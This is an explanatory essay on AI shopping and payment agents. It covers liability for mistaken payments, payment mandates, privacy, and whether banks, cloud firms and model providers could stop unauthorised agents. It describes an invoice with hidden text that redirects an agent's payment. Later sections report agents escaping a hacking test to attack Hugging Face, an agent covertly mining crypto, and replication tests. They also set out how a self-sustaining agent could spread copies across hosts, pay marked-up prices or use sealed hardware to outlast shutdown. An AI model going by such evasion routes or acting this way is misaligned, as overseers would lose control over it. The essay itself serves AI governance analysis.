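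The law is least settled on who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. RUSI's commentary describes a hypothetical very small British business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to use new bank details, and the agent follows the instruction.

The bank must refund unauthorised payments, so the owner could claim that this was one. But British law lets a customer consent in advance, and the bank could reply that she gave the agent authority to pay invoices. The compulsory refund scheme for people tricked into sending money may not cover her either, because it applies when a fraudster deceives "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software. RUSI concludes that such payments fall into a grey area between unauthorised payments and those the scheme covers.

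Whether she authorised the payment depends largely on how broad her consent was. If she had allowed payments only to existing suppliers at verified account numbers, she could plausibly argue that she never authorised this payment, and software enforcing a signed mandate with those limits would probably have stopped it. If she had told the agent to pay whatever invoices arrived, a signed mandate saying so would be good evidence for the bank.

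Freshfields suggests that British regulators might borrow the existing refund scheme, under which the sending and receiving firms each pay half of a refund of up to £85,000. Suppose a bank earned £1 on each £1,000 payment by an agent and had to cover £500 when one went to a fraudster. It would lose money if more than one payment in 500 went to a fraudster, and might prefer to refuse agents altogether. Freshfields thinks British rules on treating consumers well might require the bank to accommodate agents, or to restrict them where the risk to customers is disproportionate.

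The EU has the first of these problems too, because the British rules on unauthorised payments come from an EU directive. The British refund scheme doesn't apply in the EU.

In the United States, who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions depends partly on how it paid. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. An enforcement lawyer from New York argued there that AI providers should bear the loss. This resembles the least-cost avoider argument, since the provider, unlike the bank, can improve the agent. Making providers liable would also encourage them to ask for approval of every purchase, as OpenAI already does, because a customer who has just approved the exact items and total will find it hard to claim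 that the agent exceeded its instructions.

### What a valid mandate leaves open

A valid mandate proves that somebody agreed to certain terms, but not that the agent is safe, that it chose well or that the seller is honest. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, fraudsters set up copies of it, and a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of them in its shopping answers. If Ana had approved one of those shops, she would have paid a fraudster even if every signature was genuine, though the mandate would have limited her loss to $200.

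A user who sets a limit for an agent also hasn't agreed to everything the agent could do within it. For example, someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 hasn't agreed to a particular hotel or a non-refundable fare. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a new standard that records which terms the agent accepted and blocks riskier choices until a person approves them.

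AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign a mandate on the user's behalf after showing her the terms. The shop then relies on that company to get her approval. A dishonest company, or a thief with its signing key, could produce valid mandates for purchases the user never approved.

The schemes also apply only to agents that use them. If Ana gives an agent her shop password, or lets it work in a browser where she is already logged in, the shop sees her account, her stored card and perhaps her usual device. The shop might detect the agent by its unusual speed, but a careful agent may look just like its owner. Steele reports that some retailers ban agents, which gives owners who still want to use one a reason to hide it. Honest developers will probably join an identification scheme if it means fewer declined payments, but those with something to hide have no such reason, which makes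 it harder to stop agents by cutting off their access to payments.

### Privacy and market power

A mandate can reveal a lot about its owner. A shop that knew Ana would pay up to $200 would have little reason to offer her the shoes for $150. AP2 keeps the price limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment firms, and requires the agent to reveal only the conditions that matter for the purchase. A shop that processes its own payments could still see the limit, but only after it had signed a price. AP2 also doesn't stop firms from sharing the data under separate agreements.

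Privacy conflicts with fraud prevention here. Freshfields suggests that banks may need the customer's original instruction to tell whether an agent is following it or has been hijacked, and EMVCo's framework is meant to give payment firms such information. The instruction could reveal that Ana is looking for a divorce lawyer or a cancer drug, whereas an ordinary card payment would show the bank only the seller's name and the amount. A statement saying only that the purchase met her conditions would expose much less, but it would give the bank less to check.

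Another objection is that whoever decides which agents to trust also decides which AI companies can sell shopping agents. If 10,000 shops each had to assess 50 providers, they would have to make 500,000 decisions. Shops would instead rely on a shared list, probably run by a card network, or accept only the few largest providers. A small developer left off the list would be in much the same position as a lawful seller on a list of terminated merchants.

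Supporters answer that the leading protocols are open, so anyone can build an agent that follows them. AP2 also lets a bank or another trusted issuer give Ana a digital credential that she can use to authorise many agents, so a shop would need to trust only the issuer. These credentials would help small developers considerably if shops accepted them. But AP2 lets shops accept only agents they already trust, and a shop worried about fraud has good reason to do so.

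## Whether banks and sellers could stop an unauthorised AI agent

An unauthorised agent is one that acts without the consent of any accountable person or in breach of a legal ban. Banks and sellers can't expect such an agent to identify itself, so they would have to detect it themselves, then refuse its money or refuse to sell it what it needs.

### Denton's proposal

An AI system can run on several companies' servers in several countries, so there may be no single machine to unplug. Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, suggests in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) that payment firms could cut off an agent's access to money instead. His post appeared on the Bank's staff blog, where authors give their own views. He argues that an agent becomes much more capable once it can spend money, because it can hire people, rent computers and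 buy advertising. Payments are also easy to measure and pass through a few firms that can see and block them. Cutting an agent off from Visa, Swift or Stripe could stop it from acting on any meaningful scale.

Denton lists several tools governments could use. They could make owners register every wallet an agent controls, and could cap what the wallet spends or restrict what it buys. They could tighten the rules for the software connections agents use to reach payment services, and require firms to flag unusual payments and pass them to a person. They could also prepare powers to deny agents service in a dangerous situation. People's own payments would stay as they are, and governments could relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated. Denton expects enough friction to discourage what governments want to prevent, but not perfect enforcement.

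To the objection that an agent could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, he replies that most buying and hiring still depends on the regulated financial system. An agent with cryptocurrency must usually go through an exchange to get ordinary money, and he expects even decentralised networks to develop a few dominant firms.

The Bank of England has not adopted the proposal, but its deputy governor Sarah Breeden has warned that AI agents in trading and payments could require changes to regulation, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

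Registration and spending caps work only if firms can tell which customers are agents. Denton draws here on *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which proposes shared systems outside the agent that would tie it to a legal person, shape how it deals with others, and detect and repair the harm it does. One is an agent channel, a separate entrance to a website for agents. If a malicious program were spreading from agent to agent, the website could close that entrance and keep serving people. Another is an agent ID, which works rather like a car's number plate. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only when someone had a good reason to ask.

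Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a separate channel for agents does little if most agents use the ordinary route, and that thieves can steal IDs. Certificates of good behaviour can also mislead. They cite a study of a well-known privacy seal for websites, which found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Against an agent that hides, a bank would need systems for detecting and remedying harm, but these are still relatively immature, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

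### What an agent without an owner has to buy

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI system that keeps itself running by earning money and spending it on its own upkeep. Such an agent can support itself when

*expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts*

Each of these costs is a payment that the recipient could refuse. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which favours such agents, adds the labour of other agents to the list, and some tasks need a human.

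| What the agent needs | Who sells it | What the seller can see |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and storage | Cloud companies and small hosting firms | The account, the payments and the amount of computing |
| Use of an AI model | AI companies and firms that host open models | Everything the agent sends to the model |
| Human labour | Freelance platforms and agencies | The task, the messages and the payment |
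| Data, tools and other agents' work | Online services | Often a single request and payment |

The hosting company has the most direct control. If it shuts down the only server an agent runs on, the agent stops, however much money is in its wallet. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could reduce this risk by keeping copies with several companies. It would then keep running as long as it started new copies faster than the companies shut down old ones.

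The company that supplies an agent's model sees the most of what the agent does. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using that company's logs to trace an agent to an account. Suppose an agent is harassing a shop's staff. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive reference code in a message that the agent will read, then asks AI companies to search their logs from the next few minutes for that code. A company that finds it can identify the account behind the agent and suspend it. In tests this worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator wasn't trying to evade it. For operators who rewrite incoming messages, the researchers hide the signal in the meaning of the text, so that removing it also removes information the agent needs.

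This could be a cheaper way to find a bad agent than watching millions of payments. But it works only after somebody has noticed the harm, and it doesn't work on an agent that runs an openly available model on servers it rents. The hosting company is the one supplier that such an agent can't avoid.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

A bank must find out who its customer is, whereas a cloud company mainly wants to know whether the customer will pay. American cloud companies may not serve anyone on the US sanctions list, but that duty helps only when the government already has a name to put on the list.

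The United States has considered going further by making cloud companies identify their foreign customers. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for this in January 2021, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report foreigners who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. More than a year later the rules were still only a proposal. Even if adopted, they wouldn't have covered servers rented by American companies, and they weren't designed to detect whether software was making the decisions.

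There is also little law on stopping agents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and Congress had not passed a law specifying who may order a running system to stop. Perez proposes an emergency power to order such stops at the infrastructure level, including at cloud companies.

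A small bank can be pressured through the correspondent bank and card networks it needs, whereas a small hosting firm can rent out a server without Amazon's consent. Spammers, likewise, could replace a server far more easily than an account for taking card payments. This difference exists even though cloud computing is more concentrated than banking by market share. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell more than half of all cloud computing, while the United States alone has thousands of banks.

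That supports Denton's emphasis on payments, provided the hosting firm wants to be paid by card or bank transfer. An agent that runs its own large model also needs several expensive chips. Fewer firms rent these out than ordinary servers, but thousands of lawful companies rent them too.

### What agents have managed so far

In 2024 METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined how future agents might earn money, buy computing power and copy themselves with nobody in charge, and found no decisive barrier.

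The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested parts of this with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that includes gaining access to financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new servers and staying there.

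The tasks were simplified, and a real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. With a 60 percent chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. At 90 percent per stage, that rises to about 66 percent, so fairly ordinary improvements at each stage can make overall success much more likely. Models have improved a great deal since summer 2025.

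METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

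In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. According to Perez, 700 of them compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Researchers have since found that the agents reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve evidence, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*.

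Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with Alibaba caught an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency during training, though nobody had told it to. Mining earns money from computing power and doesn't require a customer or an employer.

There is much less evidence of agents supporting themselves by trade. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $1.20 an hour before costs. They also cite a 2025 test in which agents completed 2.5 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard, though that figure is now old. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that the vast majority of the crypto investment "agents" it examined didn't trade autonomously. The software in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) is built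 to rent servers with Bitcoin and copy itself onto them, but its developers tested it on a replica of the market.

So far, agents have been better at taking resources than at earning and spending money. This is a problem for Denton's proposal, because neither OpenAI's agents nor Alibaba's needed a bank.

### An agent using its owner's account

Suppose Corran, a tile importer, has an AI agent that is meant to order packaging but starts renting servers and charging them to the company card. The bank that issued the card sees a long-standing customer paying a well-known cloud company, which is normal. The cloud company sees a customer whose payments go through. The AI company has a record of what the agent was doing, but may have no reason to look at it.

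Ana is the person most likely to notice, when she reads the card statement. Denton describes a real, harmless case in which a Washington Post journalist's OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him first. Once a customer complains, the card issuer has good reason to act, because it may have to refund the charge and will want to prevent another. A spending cap would limit the damage even if nobody noticed, but it wouldn't prevent bad purchases within the limit. *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), lists the misuse of valid permission among the problems that nobody has fully solved.

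None of this helps if the owner isn't watching or is content to keep paying. OpenAI was supplying the computing power for its escaped agents, so there was no suspicious purchase for a bank or a cloud company to refuse.

### An agent with an accomplice or a front company

A human helper, whether willing or deceived, could own a company and open its bank account on an agent's behalf. The bank's checks would show a real person who owns a real company, and the bank might never ask about the software that makes the decisions.

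Monitoring might still raise an alert if the company's payments didn't match its stated business. The bank could then question the helper, file a suspicious activity report or close the account. If the money came from fraud, the existing rules would apply, with their usual weaknesses. But if the agent earned the money by translating documents and spent it on servers, the company would look to a bank like a small technology business. Handling lawful earnings isn't money laundering, so the bank would have little reason to act unless a law banned such agents or an official told it which company was involved.

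The law has more influence over a person who helps an unauthorised agent than over the agent itself. The helper can go to prison, and she may also lose her nerve, keep the money or go to the police. Qu and colleagues propose holding people liable if they materially enable such an agent or profit from it. That could deter many developers, because anyone who releases an agent to make money has to receive that money, and investigators can trace it. It would be less of a deterrent to someone who releases an agent as an experiment and wants nothing in return.

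Agents can also hire people for single tasks. Qu and colleagues point to RentAHuman, a platform that lets agents pay people to do things in the physical world. Such a platform could check who is paying, keep records and refuse suspicious jobs, but a worker who sees only one errand probably couldn't tell what it was for.

### An agent with only a crypto wallet

An agent that holds its own crypto doesn't need a bank account or a human helper. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that this creates new kinds of harm, because no institution can halt most crypto transactions, reverse them or easily connect them to a person. An agent could also publish a smart contract that keeps defrauding people after the agent is shut down.

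Exchanges and stablecoin issuers might still notice such an agent. An exchange would probably act because the law requires it to check its customers, and an issuer would probably act because it had received a lawful order. The fact that software controls an address isn't by itself a reason to freeze it, since many lawful businesses use software to move their tokens. A firm selling servers or model access could also ask who its customer was, but it might have no duty to ask.

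Denton's reply on crypto works only if the agent has to go through an exchange, and that is becoming less certain. Qu and colleagues list services that sell model access for cryptocurrency. Bankless, a crypto news outlet, describes a marketplace that sells servers and model access for stablecoins without requiring an account or identity check. An agent that was paid in stablecoins and could spend them there would never need ordinary money.

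The market for such payments may still be small. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) notes that transactions on the x402 protocol have fallen considerably, and questions whether the early demand was genuine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also points out that having a wallet does not make an agent autonomous.

Marino and Juels suggest spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, ways to reverse transactions, and off-switches for smart contracts. Somebody has to build these in, so most of them protect people from a badly behaved agent only if its developer was careful. Two other suggestions need less cooperation: watching blockchains for patterns typical of agents, and having stablecoin issuers and similar firms require proof of human approval for unusual payments.

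Operating without a bank also puts the agent's own money at risk. Marino and Juels describe one agent that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that an attacker tricked into handing over $100,000. No bank could reverse either payment. An agent that needs its savings to keep running could lose them all this way.

Some designs would leave even the developer unable to control the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that run inside sealed hardware, use keys that nobody can extract, and pay for their own computing from what they earn. Model providers, hardware makers and computing networks each supply a part, but none can see inside the sealed hardware. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once an agent has copied itself across open networks, no party can shut it down everywhere.

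Such an agent still has to earn money, perhaps through freelance platforms or advertising networks. These companies often know more about their sellers than a small hosting firm knows about its customers, and they can close an account or withhold its earnings. They already have reasons to check identities, because customers want somebody to hold responsible for bad work.

### What a mark-up can do

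Suppose an agent earns $10 an hour and pays $6 an hour for computing, and most hosting firms start checking their customers. The agent turns to a firm that doesn't check, which charges more because it has less competition. The agent can pay up to $10 an hour, a mark-up of about 67 percent, before it loses money. At any lower mark-up it keeps running, and the firm makes extra profit from it.

Checks by most firms would therefore raise the agent's costs without stopping it. As the earlier figures showed, a customer who needs only one willing seller out of fifty can easily find one. The checks would stop this agent only if they left no willing sellers, or so few that the price rose by more than two-thirds. An agent that cost less to run would be even harder to price out. Qu and colleagues cite a model whose maker reports running costs of about $1 an hour. If an agent could earn $10 an hour with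 that model, it could pay ten times the normal price.

However, the tax could stop an agent from multiplying even if it didn't stop the agent from running. Suppose a new copy costs $600 to set up. At the normal price, the agent saves $4 an hour and can afford a copy after about six days. With a 50 percent mark-up, it pays $9 an hour, saves $1 and needs 25 days. If hosting firms find and close each copy after 14 days on average, a copy paying the normal price can fund about two more in that time, so the number of copies grows. With the mark-up, each copy can fund only about half of another, so the number shrinks.

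The example leaves out a lot, such as copies of the agent that share their savings. But it shows why incomplete checks may be worth having if somebody is also closing accounts. Lower earnings have the same effect, since a 40 percent fall in this agent's income would use up its whole surplus.

Qu and colleagues conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", and add that a few agents could still do great harm. That may be true of an agent attempting one destructive act, but for most crimes the number of offenders matters a lot.

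### Do Kraakman's conditions hold?

Kraakman's conditions for making a third party responsible require serious misconduct that penalties on the wrongdoer can't deter. An agent without an owner is especially hard to deter, since a court can't imprison it and may not find its money. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that the usual search for a responsible owner may be futile. An agent using its owner's account meets the condition much less well, because the law can pursue the owner or the developer. The misconduct also needs a definition. Fraud and hacking are already crimes, but an agent that sells translations may have broken no law.

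Kraakman also asks whether the firm has enough reason of its own to step in. Card issuers have some reason to stop an unauthorised agent, as they do with ordinary card fraud. A legal duty would change the most for hosting firms paid in advance, which have little reason to act because an agent that pays on time and never asks for support is a good customer.

Reliable prevention is the hardest condition to meet. A card network can usually keep an agent from paying by card, but the agent may have other ways to pay. Amazon can refuse to host it, but a small firm abroad may accept. If the agent steals computing power, it doesn't need to pay or find a willing host. Prevention would be most reliable for agents that depend on one of the few leading models, because the company that runs the model can cut off the agent's account at once.

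Checking a customer's identity papers is fairly cheap, but finding an agent that uses genuine papers is expensive. Cloud companies would have the same trouble with false alarms as banks. If 100 of a company's million customers were unauthorised agents, and a test caught 80 of them but wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, fewer than one in 100 alerts would be correct. It makes more sense to ask cloud companies to respond quickly to reports of harm than to search all their customers for agents.

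### Theft, speed and lawful customers

Payment controls can't stop an agent that steals what it needs, but theft is harder to hide than a purchase. A hosting firm has no reason to investigate a customer who pays, but Hugging Face had good reason to investigate an intruder, and it stopped the attack. Controls that push agents from buying to stealing might therefore make them easier to catch, although there would be more victims of theft.

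Even when an agent does buy things, stopping it can take days. If an agent has $1,000 in credit with a hosting firm and spends $6 an hour, it can keep running for almost a week after a bank cuts off its income. The hosting firm can stop it in minutes, but only after somebody has identified the right account. It took four days to connect the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, even though the agents belonged to a large company that was investigating them itself.

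Perez had two language models classify reports of about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone was in a position to stop an agent but didn't, they usually lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. Denton's powers to deny service would therefore need tested procedures for finding and closing an account, as well as a law permitting it.

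Fast action is also more likely to hurt lawful customers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access didn't return until 1 July. A cloud company ordered to cut off unauthorised agents could likewise be unable to identify them, and so cut off lawful customers too. A small business that lost its servers for nearly three weeks might not survive.

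Governments could reduce that danger by checking only customers who rent large amounts of computing, and by giving anyone cut off a quick appeal. The limit on checks would exempt most small businesses, but it would also miss an agent that needs only a few servers.
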